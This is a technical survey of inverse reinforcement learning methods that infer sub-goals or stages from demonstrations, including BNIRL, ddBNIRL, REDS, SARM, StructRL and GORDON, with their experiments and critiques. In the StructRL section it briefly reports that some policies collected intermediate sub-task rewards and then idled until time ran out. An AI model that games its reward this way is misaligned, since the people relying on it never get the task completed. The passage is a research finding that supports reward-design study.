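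To save computation, BNIRL limits the possible sub-goals to states that appear in the demonstrations. The program can then compute all the Q-functions once, before sampling begins. This restriction assumes that the demonstrator eventually reached every sub-goal, though not necessarily by the best route.

### Tests on grids

Michini and How tested the method on a grid of 20 by 20 cells with walls. The agent could move in eight directions or stay put, and a move went in the chosen direction 70 per cent of the time. In the first test, a simulated demonstrator visited three sub-goals in turn. After 100 rounds of sampling, the sub-goals sampled most often were the correct ones. Some steps still moved between groups because the demonstrator's action at those steps suited more than one sub-goal.

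The second test used data from a single reward, a weighted sum of distances to six points, which suits ordinary IRL but violates BNIRL's assumptions. BNIRL still matched the demonstrator's actions as well as three established methods did, though their running times differed. The three methods were Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning; maximum margin planning, which searches for a reward that separates the demonstrated behaviour from the alternatives; and Bayesian IRL, which infers a probability distribution over single reward functions.

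| Method | Set-up time (seconds) | Time per iteration (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| BNIRL | 15.3 | 0.21 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 0.42 | 1.65 |
| Maximum margin planning | 0.41 | 1.16 |
| Bayesian IRL | 0.56 | 3.27 |

BNIRL starts by solving one decision problem for each distinct state in the demonstrations, while the other methods solve a new one at every iteration. After 20 iterations, by which time all but Bayesian IRL had converged, BNIRL had taken about 20 seconds in total, Abbeel and Ng's method 33 and maximum margin planning 24. Michini and How had not optimised any of the code, so small differences in these times mean little. How the amount of computation grows matters more. Five demonstrations of 15 actions contain at most 75 distinct states, so BNIRL never had to solve more than 75 decision problems, however long it sampled.

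In the third test, the demonstrator visited four sub-goals in a loop and ended where it started. The three established methods failed to converge because, as in the corridor, no reward based only on position could explain the demonstrator's behavior. BNIRL recovered all four sub-goals.

All three tests score a method by how often its actions disagree with the demonstrator's on the recorded steps. They do not measure how it acts in states the demonstrator never visited, where BNIRL has its main weakness.

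### From a list of sub-goals to a plan

Šošić, Rueckert and colleagues (2018) analyze and rebuild BNIRL in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling*. Their main objection is to how BNIRL handles prediction. To act in a new state, the agent must first know which sub-goal applies there, but the Chinese restaurant process depends only on how many steps each sub-goal has, not on where or when those steps happened.

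Suppose BNIRL has split the corridor demonstration perfectly, assigning the first two moves to cell 1 and the other four to cell 5. With a concentration of 1, it predicts that the next sub-goal is cell 1 with probability 2/7, cell 5 with probability 4/7 and a new sub-goal with probability 1/7. These probabilities are the same in every cell, both before and after the first errand. Michini and How suggest choosing the most probable group for the agent's current state, but Šošić and colleagues show that this calculation doesn't depend on the state. The corridor agent would therefore always choose cell 5 and never run the first errand.

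Michini and How also mention the simpler method of visiting the sub-goals as waypoints in the order of the demonstration. In 2015, Michini and colleagues developed this into a full procedure that turns each sub-goal into an option, a small policy with its own rules for when to start and stop. The procedure derives those rules from the distance to each sub-goal and the order in which the expert reached them. The resulting plan is ordered, much like SWIRL's list of transition regions, and would solve the corridor example.

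The procedure runs only after the inference has finished, though, so it can't correct a bad grouping. If the demonstrator makes one odd move during a steady approach, BNIRL may give that move its own sub-goal, since nothing in the model favours keeping neighbouring steps together. Šošić and colleagues also note some practical limits. The procedure needs a measure of distance between states, which is easy to define for positions on a map but hard for abstract states. It can't combine several recordings that don't line up in time, or use isolated state-action pairs without timestamps. It makes sense only if the expert actually reached the sub-goals or came close to them.

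### Near goals, corners and the size of the reward

The softmax rule uses Q-values that are proportional to the reward $c$, so doubling $c$ has the same effect as doubling $\beta$. Either change implies a more skilled demonstrator, although doubling $c$ changes neither the task nor the best behaviour. There is no natural scale for $\beta$, yet its value strongly affects how many sub-goals the model finds.

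Discounting also makes the rule favour sub-goals near the recorded path. The values below give the chance that the agent moves towards its sub-goal in a corridor long enough to fit the larger distances, with a discount of 0.9 and $\beta = 3$.

| Distance to sub-goal | Softmax, reward 1 | Softmax, reward 2 | Normalised rule, any reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cell | 94% | over 99% | 95% |
| 10 cells | 74% | 89% | 95% |
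| 20 cells | 59% | 67% | 95% |

The model would rate a demonstrator who walked straight towards something 20 cells away as barely better than random, so it would tend to place the sub-goal close to where the recording stopped. That's a poor guess if the recording ended early.

A third effect comes from the shape of the world. When moves are noisy, an agent in open space often slips off its goal. Walls keep an agent in a corner from slipping as far, so it collects the reward more often. Corner goals therefore have larger Q-values, which give higher probabilities to the demonstrated actions. Šošić and colleagues show this with a short recording of someone moving straight up a grid. The likely goals should lie around the vertical line ahead, but the softmax rule also gives high probability to the top corners.

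They repair all this by rescaling the Q-values in each state so that the worst action scores 0 and the best scores 1:

$$Q^{\bullet}(s,a \mid g) = \frac{Q^*(s,a \mid g) - \min_{a'} Q^*(s,a' \mid g)}{\max_{a'} Q^*(s,a' \mid g) - \min_{a'} Q^*(s,a' \mid g)}$$

If all the actions are equally good, they all get the same score. With the rescaling, multiplying the reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it doesn't change the scores, because both changes cancel. The parameter $\beta$ also has a fixed meaning, since the best action is $e^\beta$ times as likely as the worst in every state and task. In the grid example, the rescaling reduced the false peaks at the corners and spread the probability along the path ahead.

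### Grouping by place or by time

The second fix replaces the Chinese restaurant process with one that takes distance into account, hence the name ddBNIRL (distance-dependent BNIRL). In the new process, each customer either sits alone or chooses another customer to sit with, and is more likely to choose someone nearby. Customers linked by a chain of these choices share a table, and therefore a sub-goal.

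One of the two versions, ddBNIRL-S, is spatial. Its customers are the states of the world, and each state has exactly one sub-goal. The distance from state $i$ to state $j$ is the average number of steps an agent would need to get there by the best route. Two cells on opposite sides of a wall are therefore far apart, even if they almost touch on the map. The program calculates these distances from policies it has already computed, so nobody has to design a distance measure by hand. Adding a small constant to the linking score lets distant regions share a sub-goal, which helps when the expert approaches the same place from several directions.

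In the temporal version, ddBNIRL-T, the customers are the recorded steps and the distance is the time between them. A step usually joins its neighbours in time, so a single odd move is less likely to create a new stage. The same state can have different sub-goals at different times.

The sampler redraws one link at a time. When a new link would join two groups $C_1$ and $C_2$, its weight is the linking score multiplied by

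$$\frac{\mathcal{L}(C_1 \cup C_2)}{\mathcal{L}(C_1)\,\mathcal{L}(C_2)}$$

where $\mathcal{L}(C)$ is the probability of all the actions in group $C$ if they share one sub-goal, averaged over the possible sub-goals. Consider the corridor again, with every cell equally likely as a sub-goal and the right move nine times as likely as the wrong one. For the two moves left and the three free moves right, the ratio is about 0.05, because no single cell explains both. For the move right from cell 2 and the next two moves right, it is about 1.35, so the model prefers to join them. Changing one link can move a whole block of steps at once, and this helps the sampler explore the possible groupings faster than BNIRL's step-by-step reassignment.

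ddBNIRL-S cannot represent the corridor task on position alone. The demonstrator goes left and right from cell 3 at different times, and with one sub-goal per cell, one of those moves has to count as a mistake. Šošić and colleagues discuss this kind of case in general. If the state contains everything the expert uses to decide, a fixed sub-goal per state is enough, and the modeller can add missing context to the state. With the corridor's bit included, the spatial version works. The temporal version is for cases where the intention really changes or the context is unknown.

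However, it does not give a complete plan. It outputs a separate policy for each phase of the recording, and the phases are tied to recording times. A robot that moved more slowly than the expert and looked up its phase by the clock would switch too early, like a corridor agent that counted its moves. To run the phases in order, one still has to add a rule based on the robot's current state, such as switching when it enters a region around each sub-goal.

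### What the ddBNIRL experiments found

The broadest test used randomly generated decision problems with 100 states and 10 actions. Šošić and colleagues placed rewards between 0 and 1 on a chosen number of random states, then generated ten-step recordings of an expert who took the best action 90 per cent of the time. They compared ddBNIRL-S with BNIRL, MaxEnt IRL, Abbeel and Ng's method, and a method that infers the policy without any reward. They also built an extended BNIRL, which gives each new state the sub-goal of the nearest recorded step after inference. They scored each method by its loss in value relative to the optimal policy over all states, averaged over 100 runs, so the test also measured behaviour away from the demonstrations.

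When few states had a reward, all the sub-goal methods did well with very little data. When rewards were dense, both forms of BNIRL became much worse, while ddBNIRL-S still beat every alternative. This success is a little surprising, because a short list of sub-goals should describe behaviour least well when rewards are dense. The gap between ddBNIRL-S and extended BNIRL suggests that distance is more useful during the inference than afterwards, but ddBNIRL also changed the likelihood, which may account for part of the gap.

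Šošić and colleagues next used a real robot arm, which recorded its motion as people guided it by hand. They kept only the horizontal position of the arm's end, sampled five times a second, and reduced each action to one of eight directions. In one task, the arm visited several markers and returned to its start. Using four recordings and a grid of 432 squares, each 2 cm wide, ddBNIRL-S divided the space into regions that matched the parts of the task.

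The recordings went around the middle of the workspace, so the model was highly uncertain about what the expert would do there. SWIRL's segmentation returns one set of regions without indicating how uncertain they are. In a further simulation, Šošić and colleagues used the model's uncertainty to choose the states in which to ask the expert for the next action, and the model learned faster than it did with randomly chosen states.

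To test ddBNIRL-T, they recorded eight data sets and marked the true sub-goals by hand. They measured the distance between the marked and inferred sub-goals at each moment and took the median over each recording. On average, ddBNIRL-T reduced this error by more than 70 per cent compared with BNIRL, and in most cases the remaining error was about 1 cm, the width of one grid square. Both methods made larger errors around the switches between sub-goals, where the hand labels are partly subjective.

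This is good evidence that the repairs improve on BNIRL, but weaker evidence about sub-goal inference in general, because the researchers labelled the data themselves and the tasks were movements in a plane. Both methods also processed the whole recording before identifying any sub-goal, so, as with transition state clustering, their accuracy doesn't show whether a robot could identify its stage while acting.

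### Rewards that switch by a hidden Markov chain

A third approach treats the active reward as a hidden variable that changes over time. At each step the expert follows one of several rewards, then either keeps it or switches to another with some probability. The learner must infer which reward was active at each step from the states and actions alone. Unlike ddBNIRL, these models estimate the probability of each switch directly.

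An early version came from Surana and Srivastava (2014), who, according to Šošić and colleagues, started from a hidden Markov model that segments recordings by changes in the dynamics and replaced each rule of motion with an MDP. Each segment then corresponds to a reward and a policy, so the model can generalise to new states in a way that a rule of motion cannot. The prior lets the data determine the number of rewards and favours staying with the current one. Ranchod and colleagues (2015) extended the model so that different demonstrations could share some skills and not others. This is useful for a collection of related tasks but takes a lot of computation, because each round of Gibbs sampling requires several complete runs of IRL. BNIRL avoids these repeated runs by restricting every reward to a single state and solving all the decision problems in advance.

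In an ordinary hidden Markov chain, the probability of switching to another reward depends only on the current reward, so the chain is a poor model of tasks whose stages end at particular places. In the corridor, the first stage of the demonstration lasts two moves, which fits a chain that switches with probability one half after each move. An agent that followed this chain would turn round at cell 2 half the time, before completing the first errand.

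Nguyen, Low and Jaillet (2015), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions*, let the odds depend on the state as well. They write the probability of switching from reward $r$ to reward $r'$ in state $s$ as

$$\tau(r, s, r') = \frac{\exp(\omega_{rr'}^\top \varphi_s)}{1 + \sum_{\bar r} \exp(\omega_{r \bar r}^\top \varphi_s)}$$

Here $\varphi_s$ lists features of the state that might prompt a switch and $\omega_{rr'}$ holds their weights. The sum covers all the rewards except one reference reward, which receives the remaining probability. The corridor is no longer a problem, because the agent switches rewards only when it reaches cell 1.

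This rule is close to a probabilistic version of SWIRL's Markov segmentation, so an agent can apply it while acting. The agent solves the decision problem for each reward beforehand and switches policies according to the rule.

Nguyen and colleagues fit the model by expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two steps. The first estimates how likely each reward was to be active at each moment, given the current parameters. The second adjusts the rewards and the switching weights to fit those estimates. After this converges, they use the Viterbi algorithm, a standard method for hidden Markov models, to find the most likely sequence of rewards for each recording, which divides the recording into segments.

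The user has to choose the number of rewards in advance. Fitting is also slow, because each adjustment to a reward requires solving its decision problem again, and the work of tracking switches between rewards grows with the square of the number of rewards. The procedure can settle on a poor solution, so Nguyen and colleagues ran it from 20 random starting points and kept the best result.

They first tested the method on two grids of 5 by 5 cells, each with a simulated expert who switched between two rewards. In the second grid, an expert heading for the destination almost never switched on open ground, but in a cell with a barrier had about a 27 per cent chance of switching to the reward for returning to the start. The researchers removed every recording that passed through one particular barrier cell, and the fitted model still predicted the switching odds there accurately because it had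 learned the effect of barriers from other cells. A table with separate odds for each cell would have had no data for the cell they left out.

The real data came from 59 taxis in Singapore that drove between the same two points on a network of 193 road segments. The model found one reward for driving straight to the destination and another for making a detour along certain roads. Drivers heading straight to the destination rarely switched to the other reward, whatever their speed. Drivers on a detour tended to stay on it while moving slowly and leave it once they could go fast. The model used four numbers to describe the switching, whereas a separate probability for each segment and reward would have required 386.

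On all three data sets, the model gave the recorded trajectories a higher likelihood than a version that allowed only one reward per trajectory. This supports switching between rewards, but it does not show that an agent using the rewards would finish a task. The method finds the order of the rewards in each recording, but it does not produce an ordered plan, because the switching rule may send an agent back to a reward it has already followed. A driver can reasonably return to an earlier intention, but returning to the first stage would be a problem for a surgical robot halfway through a stitch.

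*Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action with a Bayesian Nonparametric Subgoal Model* (2015) models how people interpret one another's actions, and it infers the order of sub-goals as well as the sub-goals themselves. Each table in its Chinese restaurant process represents a whole sequence of sub-goals, and each customer is a complete recording. The model therefore outputs a set of ordered plans, and two people who reach the same destination through different intermediate stops can have different plans. SWIRL, by contrast, requires the same order in every demonstration.

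### Switching rewards in animal behaviour

Much recent work on switching rewards concerns animals. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) divides an animal's trajectory into segments with different intentions and solves a separate IRL problem for each. It predicted behaviour better than existing methods on several sets of animal recordings, and the results suggested that intentions change in steps rather than smoothly. Every method that cuts a recording into stages assumes this, so the finding would support them all if it holds more widely.

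In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) let both rewards and policies depend on what an animal did before. Their method is also called SWIRL, short for "switching IRL", but is unrelated to Krishnan and colleagues' sequential windowed method. It describes long behaviour as a series of short decision processes, each with its own reward. As motivation, Ke and colleagues cite experiments in which mice base new decisions on earlier rewards, states and choices. On simulated and real recordings, their method did better than models without this kind of history dependence.

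Remembering past states multiplies the number of cases a model has to cover. Krishnan and colleagues' SWIRL limits this growth by adding only the stage number to the current state. The methods also have different aims. An animal that roams freely has no list of stages to complete, so a description of its rewards and the switches between them is useful even if it doesn't put the rewards in order.

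### Joint inference or segmenting first

Šošić and colleagues criticise HIRL for working in isolated steps, each of which passes a single best guess to the next. If the segmenter misses a boundary, the reward-fitting step cannot restore it. Joint inference can revise the boundaries when the rewards fit badly, and it can show that two splits are almost equally good. But Šošić and colleagues did not include HIRL in their experiments, so they have not directly tested this advantage over motion-based segmentation.

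What the method can observe often matters more. Joint inference has the advantage when the motion changes but the goal does not, as in the walk around the wall, but it is at a disadvantage when a stage ends and the demonstrator keeps choosing the same direction. In the earlier rail example, the gripper moves quickly to about 12 cm and then continues slowly in the same direction. If an action is just a direction, every step is a move to the right, and a single sub-goal at the far end explains them all. Adding speed to the actions may not help, because a discounted reward at one state makes it best to arrive as soon as possible, so the model would treat the slow moves as mistakes. Transition state clustering easily marks the boundary.

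Joint inference also requires much more knowledge of the task. BNIRL and ddBNIRL need the transition probabilities and a finite list of states to compute Q-values for each possible sub-goal. BNIRL also needs the expert's actions, while ddBNIRL can use the transition probabilities to infer missing actions from successive states. With ordinary value iteration, the computation needed to solve one decision problem grows with the square of the number of states. Halving the width of the squares on the robot's grid would produce four times as many states and require about 16 times as much computation per sub-goal, or 64 times as much in total if every square could be a sub-goal. Describing the state with six measurements, each divided into ten levels, already gives a million possible states.

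To reduce this computation, Michini and colleagues used approximate planning and compared the demonstrator's actions with those of existing controllers, which meant they did not have to divide the state and action spaces into cells, according to Arora and Doshi. The comparison requires a controller that can already steer the system to any proposed sub-goal. Such controllers are common for vehicles, but for a task like tensioning gauze, building one may be most of the work. Transition state clustering needs only the recorded states, which is a strong reason to segment first when a robot has continuous measurements and no reliable model of its surroundings.

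## Taking sub-goals from human labels, language models or video

A change of motion or a choice of direction is only indirect evidence that a stage has ended. Someone who knows the task can mark the stages instead, which removes the guesswork. Labeling takes time, though, so it is worthwhile only if it saves more effort than it requires.

### Advice at two levels

In 2007 Kolter, Abbeel and Ng taught a four-legged robot to cross rough ground this way. Even an expert finds it hard to choose every foothold in a long crossing, so they took advice separately at two levels, the route for the body and the best place for a foot at a particular spot. An expert could give both kinds of advice without being able to demonstrate the whole crossing.

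Le, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much effort an expert needs to give advice at two levels. A meta-controller picks the next sub-goal, such as "go to the elevator", and a separate policy for each sub-goal chooses the basic actions. The expert can label sub-goals, label individual actions, or just check whether an attempt reached its sub-goal. Checking usually takes the least effort, because it's easier to see that a robot has reached the elevator than to mark every correct turn on the way.

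Their main algorithm extends DAgger, an established method in which the expert corrects the learner's own runs. It starts from a batch of demonstrations already divided by sub-goal. Each later round then works as follows:

1. The agent attempts the whole task. If it succeeds, the expert gives no further advice.
2. If it fails, the expert names the right sub-goal at each point where the agent chose one.
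3. The expert goes through the agent's sub-goals in order, for as long as they were the right ones, and inspects each attempt.
4. At the first failed attempt, the expert labels the actions in that attempt and stops.

The expert therefore never labels actions for a sub-goal the agent has just reached or in places a correct run would not visit.

Suppose a task has 10 sub-goals of 100 actions each, and every label or inspection costs one unit. Correcting a failed run without the hierarchy takes 1,000 action labels. With the hierarchy it takes at most 10 sub-goal labels, 10 inspections and 100 action labels, or 120 units. For $H_{\text{HI}}$ sub-goals of up to $H_{\text{LO}}$ actions each, Le and colleagues put the ratio of the two costs, up to a constant factor, at

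$$\frac{H_{\text{HI}} + H_{\text{LO}}}{H_{\text{HI}}\, H_{\text{LO}}}$$

For a task of a given length, the saving is greatest when the two numbers are equal.

The formula compares upper bounds on the effort the two methods require, so it doesn't prove a reduction of that size. It also leaves out the check at the end of every run, which both methods need, and the work of listing the sub-goals. In another version of the method, the expert labels only the sub-goals and Q-learning finds the actions. Someone must then write a reward and a stopping test for every sub-goal, which amounts to specifying SWIRL's local rewards and transition regions by hand. Le and colleagues tested their methods on a maze and on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, and report that adding a modest amount of expert feedback worked much better than hierarchical reinforcement learning alone.

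### Recognising stages in video

A hand-coded stopping test needs exact measurements, such as the angle of a door, which a robot with only a camera may not have. One alternative is to train a neural network to recognise the stages from labelled video.

Kim, Heo and colleagues (2025), in *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations*, call their version REDS. Every moment of a demonstration carries the number of the current sub-task, and REDS treats this number as the true reward. The result is a staircase. It favours later stages but gives no guidance within a stage, so the training has three aims:

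- The predicted reward should correlate with the staircase.
- Within an expert demonstration, a later moment should earn a slightly higher reward than an earlier one.
- The network should match each stretch of video to a sentence describing its sub-task, such as "a robot arm grabbing the door handle".

For the first aim, Kim and colleagues use a distance called EPIC, which ignores differences between rewards that cannot affect the best policy, including the $\Phi$ terms discussed earlier. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two rewards after this correction, the distance is

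$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance between two rewards is 0 for a perfect match, about 0.71 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are exact opposites. REDS's reward depends only on the camera images, so the correction only subtracts an average, which doesn't change the correlation. In practice, the first aim is for the reward to rise and fall with the stage number.

During practice, the network compares the four most recent images with the sentences and picks the closest sub-task. A small margin in favour of earlier sub-tasks makes it less likely to move on too soon. REDS keeps no progress index, which can work because a finished stage often leaves a visible change, such as an open drawer. It would fail in a long version of the corridor, where nothing looks different after the first errand.

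Expert demonstrations contain no failures, so a network trained on them alone may reward failed attempts. Kim and colleagues therefore trained an agent with the first version of the reward, collected its imperfect attempts and retrained the network on these and the demonstrations. A program labelled the attempts. When the match between video and sentence became too weak, the program treated the current sub-task as failed and gave that label to the rest of the attempt. For the furniture task described below, the researchers still corrected some labels by hand.

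The tests of REDS used eight simulated tasks with 50 demonstrations each, and the benchmark's code marked the stages. Agents learned faster with REDS than with four other learned rewards. On some tasks, including opening a drawer, agents also did better with REDS than with the benchmark's handwritten reward.

In the harder test, a real robot had to attach a leg to a table. Kim and colleagues trained REDS on 300 labelled demonstrations and 200 runs of an existing policy. The robot learned first from stored data and then from 150 practice episodes, which raised the average number of completed sub-tasks from 1.10 to 2.45. Two other learned rewards produced gains of only 0.15 and 0.05, even though a person identified the sub-tasks for one of them. An average of 2.45 still falls short of inserting the leg, because the first three sub-tasks are touching the tabletop, moving it into position, and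 gripping and lifting a leg. Kim and colleagues also say that REDS has trouble detecting small changes, such as a leg turning as the robot screws it in.

They also measured the EPIC distance between each learned reward and a reference. On the furniture task, the distance was 0.07 for REDS and at least 0.60 for the alternatives, but the reference was the sub-task labels, which REDS learns to predict. On four simulated tasks, where the reference was a handwritten reward, the distance was between 0.47 and 0.54 for REDS and between 0.56 and 0.71 for the alternatives. The REDS distances correspond to correlations of roughly 0.4 to 0.6, so REDS matched the handwritten rewards better than the alternatives did but was far from reproducing them.

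### Progress through a T-shirt fold

A common way to label progress is by the fraction of the recording that has passed, but this gives inconsistent labels when a stage takes much longer in one recording than in another. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) met this problem in *SARM* when they taught a two-armed robot to fold T-shirts. Flattening a crumpled shirt may take one movement or many, so the same flat shirt could score anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8.

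In SARM, people watch the overhead video and mark the first and last frame of each stage. The researchers discard recordings that skip a stage or contain a serious mistake. They then compute $\bar\alpha_k$, the average fraction of a recording that stage $k$ takes up, and define progress at time $t$ in that stage as

$$y_t = \sum_{j<k} \bar\alpha_j + \bar\alpha_k\, \frac{t - s_k}{e_k - s_k}$$

where $s_k$ and $e_k$ are the stage's first and last frames. For T-shirts, grabbing the shirt takes 5 per cent of the time on average, moving it to the centre 5, flattening 25, folding 55 and putting it away 10. The halfway point of flattening therefore scores 0.225 and a flat shirt scores 0.35, whether the flattening took twenty seconds or two minutes.

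One network predicts the stage, and another uses that prediction to estimate progress within it. Both take the opening frame and eight recent frames, one second apart, as input. During training, Chen and colleagues sometimes add a few earlier frames in reverse order, so that the networks also train on examples of progress being undone. Without this step, the model did just as well on human demonstrations but overestimated progress in the robot's own runs.

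To test the model, they had it sort 36 real runs into successes, partial successes and failures. SARM got 35 right, while the strongest competing method, ReWiND, got 27. Chen and colleagues report a much lower overall score for REDS than for ReWiND but the same counts of correct answers for both, so the comparison with REDS is unclear.

The training set combined 500 recordings labelled with five stages and 200 others labelled with eight. A model trained only on the 500 got 32 runs right, and one trained only on the 200 got 20. Having more recordings with rough labels seems to have helped more than having fewer with detailed labels, although the two sets differ in both size and level of detail, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

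Chen and colleagues used the reward mainly to select training data. They scored each piece of a demonstration by how much progress it made over the next 25 actions. Pieces that lost ground got no weight in behavioural cloning, fast ones got full weight, and the rest fell in between. This let them use 700 labelled recordings to grade 200 hours of demonstrations without stage labels. They started from π0, an existing general-purpose robot policy, and tested each trained version 12 times on each task:

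| Training data | Fold a flat shirt | Fold a crumpled shirt |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 hours, equal weights | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| The 20 hours of recordings that took under two minutes | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| All 200 hours, weighted by ReWiND | 6 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| All 200 hours, weighted by SARM | 10 of 12 | 8 of 12 |

A gap of 8 to 0 in 12 trials is unlikely to be luck, though a gap of 8 to 3 more easily could be. These results show that a stage-aware reward can pick out good demonstrations, but they give little evidence about whether a robot could learn to fold by practising for that reward. Chen and colleagues tried reinforcement learning on a much easier two-stage task, picking up a cube in simulation.

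Labels for folding T-shirts don't help with unloading dishes, so the team had to prepare a separate data set for that task. *SARM2* (2026) identifies this as the drawback of earlier stage-aware rewards. Its stage estimator instead sorts each segment into one of 22 classes of basic action that many tasks can share.

### Stages from a language model

In *StructRL*, Yin, Woo and colleagues (2026) give a language model only the written command and ask it for the stages. For packing a lunch, the model might propose opening the box, adding the chicken and the apple in either order, and then closing the box. SWIRL would not allow that choice of order because its stages follow a fixed sequence.

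Each sub-task must have a yes-or-no test and represent real progress. "Approach the box" lacks a clear test, and "open the gripper" can happen just as easily in a failed attempt. A fixed procedure turns the remaining sub-tasks into tests on the simulator's state, such as whether the chicken is inside the bowl. The agent earns each sub-task's reward once, and only after completing everything that must come first. The size of the reward depends on speed:

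$$\lambda_i = \frac{0.6}{1 + T_i / T_i^{\text{demo}}}$$

Here $T_i$ is the time since the last rewarded sub-task and $T_i^{\text{demo}}$ is the average time in the demonstrations. Matching the demonstrators' pace earns 0.3, and taking twice as long earns 0.2. Completing the whole task earns 2.

Yin and colleagues used these rewards to fine-tune an existing robot policy on 16 simulated kitchen tasks. Its success rate rose from 38.6 to 49.1 per cent, compared with 41.5 per cent for the best competing reinforcement learning method. In separate tests, a policy trained with only the final reward reached 41.3 per cent, and adding fixed rewards for sub-tasks in any order raised this to 47.4. Adjusting for speed added 0.5 points and enforcing the order added another 1.3. Most of the benefit therefore came from having a list of checkable sub-tasks. The last two gains are similar in size to the variation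 between evaluation runs, about one point.

Using too many sub-tasks can lower the success rate. With an average of five sub-tasks per task, the policy succeeded 50.4 per cent of the time. With 52, the rate fell to 37.6 per cent, below the 40.2 per cent it reached with the final reward alone. This is partly because small rewards add up. Completing fourteen sub-tasks at the demonstrators' pace gives a total of 4.2, more than twice the reward for finishing the task. Capping that total raised success with fourteen sub-tasks from 44.1 to 47.7 per cent. Yin and colleagues also saw some policies collect the intermediate rewards and then do nothing until time ran out.

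The method's success rate depends partly on the language model, falling from 49.1 to 45.7 per cent when the smaller Qwen3.5-9B replaced Claude Opus 4.8. The method also needs demonstrations to set the expected times, and a simulator that can detect whether each sub-task is complete. A robot in a real kitchen would have to infer this from its sensors.

### Cutting where a learned reward jumps

*GORDON* (Protopapa, Buoso and colleagues, 2026) finds the stages in videos that have no stage labels or recorded actions. It learns one reward for the whole task, cuts the videos where that reward changes sharply, and then learns a new reward for each piece.

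GORDON works with objects instead of raw pixels. It turns each frame into a graph with a node for every object, which holds the object's type and its bounding box, the box that encloses it. Links between the nodes record the distances between objects. A graph neural network, in which each node exchanges information with its neighbours, turns the graph into a list of numbers called an embedding. The weight of object $i$ in the embedding is

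$$w_i = \big(1 + (\alpha - 1)\,\text{active}_i\big)\,(1 - \text{robot}_i)$$

where $\text{active}_i$ is 1 if the object has moved and $\text{robot}_i$ is 1 if it is part of the robot. Protopapa and colleagues set $\alpha = 2$, so objects that have moved count double and the robot doesn't count at all. Suppose the robot has opened a box and put in one of two shoes. The box and the first shoe then have a weight of 2 each and the untouched shoe has a weight of 1, so their shares of the embedding are 40, 40 and 20 per cent.

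An object that has moved stays active for the rest of the run, so the embedding keeps a simple record of what the robot has already handled, much as the bit does in the corridor.

The network learns to line up the videos in time by matching frames between them. It takes a frame from one video, finds the frame with the closest embedding in another, and then finds the closest match to that frame back in the first video. Training pushes this second match toward the original frame, so the same point in the task gets a similar embedding however fast each demonstrator worked. The network must also reconstruct the objects' types and positions from the embedding, which keeps it from discarding the layout of the scene.

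The goal embedding $z_g$ is the average over the final frames of all the demonstrations, and the reward at time $t$ is the negative distance to it:

$$r_t = -\lVert z_t - z_g \rVert$$

On a long task this reward tends to rise in steps. In the shoe task, it might stay near −9 while the box is closed, jump to −6 when the lid opens and to −3 when the first shoe goes in, then approach 0 after the second. The program puts all the demonstrations on a common time scale and cuts them where the reward's slope changes sharply. Two cuts give three stages, and nobody has to choose the number of stages beforehand.

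Because the embedding leaves out the robot, a pause in the arm's motion cannot create a false boundary the way it could in transition state clustering. But the reward also cannot change while the arm reaches for an object it hasn't touched, so GORDON cannot detect a stage that ends before any object moves.

Each segment then gets its own embedding network, reward and policy. The whole-task reward measures distance from the final arrangement, which may give the agent little guidance on opening a lid. Each segment's reward instead measures distance from the average end point of that segment. Like SWIRL's quadratic reward, it favours states near a single point, but it measures distance in a space that the network has learned.

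Distance alone may not distinguish a nearly finished stage from a finished one. Protopapa and colleagues therefore train a classifier on the demonstrations, labelling the last 3 per cent of each as finished and everything earlier as unfinished. The agent receives a bonus of 5 when the classifier is confident enough that the stage is finished.

The finished system runs the policies in order and switches when it detects that a stage is complete. To make the switches easier, each policy trains from slightly varied starting states like those the previous stage might leave. Between stages, a motion planner moves the arm to the next policy's starting position without hitting anything. The planner probably helps a good deal, since the distance reward gives the arm no guidance until it moves an object.

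### GORDON's results on four long tasks

Protopapa and colleagues tested GORDON on seven simulated tasks, four of them with two or three stages. They recorded 25 demonstrations for each long task by operating the simulated robot remotely. They ran training five times for every policy, with different random seeds, and tested each trained policy in 16 episodes.

For comparison, Protopapa and colleagues wrote one reward for each whole task and a separate reward for each stage, both with access to the simulator's exact state. The table also includes published results for RoboHorizon, which uses a language model to split the task and write a reward for each stage. The figures are success rates in per cent, with standard deviations across seeds where Protopapa and colleagues give them.

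| Method | Item into drawer | Shoes into box | Shoes out of box | Empty a container | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hand-made reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hand-made reward per stage | 62.5 ± 39.9 | 68.7 ± 39.0 | 41.2 ± 39.9 | 23.8 ± 12.0 | 49.0 |
| RoboHorizon (published figures) | 48.2 | 31.2 | 36.5 | 40.5 | 39.1 |
| GORDON | 95.0 ± 11.2 | 81.5 ± 12.0 | 56.2 ± 33.1 | 64.8 ± 9.6 | 74.4 |

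Two methods that learn a single reward from video, XIRL and GraphIRL, also scored zero on all four tasks.

The rise from 0 to 49.0 per cent comes closest to isolating the effect of the split, because people wrote the rewards in both cases. But the split version also used GORDON's system for running policies in sequence, which includes the motion planner, and had two or three policies instead of one. Protopapa and colleagues don't say whether the equal training budget applied to each policy or to the whole task. Some of the gain may therefore come from the planner or from extra training.

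GORDON's lead over the hand-made stage rewards is less certain than the averages suggest, because some training runs failed completely. When taking shoes out of a box, GORDON completed the first stage 80.0 per cent of the time, with a standard deviation of 44.7. With five seeds, those numbers are possible only if four policies always succeeded and one never did. By the same calculation, two of the five policies trained with the hand-made stage rewards never completed the first stage. A single failed run can change a task's average by as much as 20 points, so the 15-point gap on this task is weak evidence that GORDON is better. Its 41-point lead on emptying a container is much more convincing, because both methods' results varied far less on that task.

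The comparison with RoboHorizon is looser because its figures come from the original benchmark, RLBench, whereas Protopapa and colleagues rebuilt the tasks in a faster simulator. On the one short task they tried in both versions, a policy reached 100 per cent success in each, but it took 900,000 steps in the original and only 150,000 in the rebuilt version. The rebuilt tasks may therefore be easier to learn.

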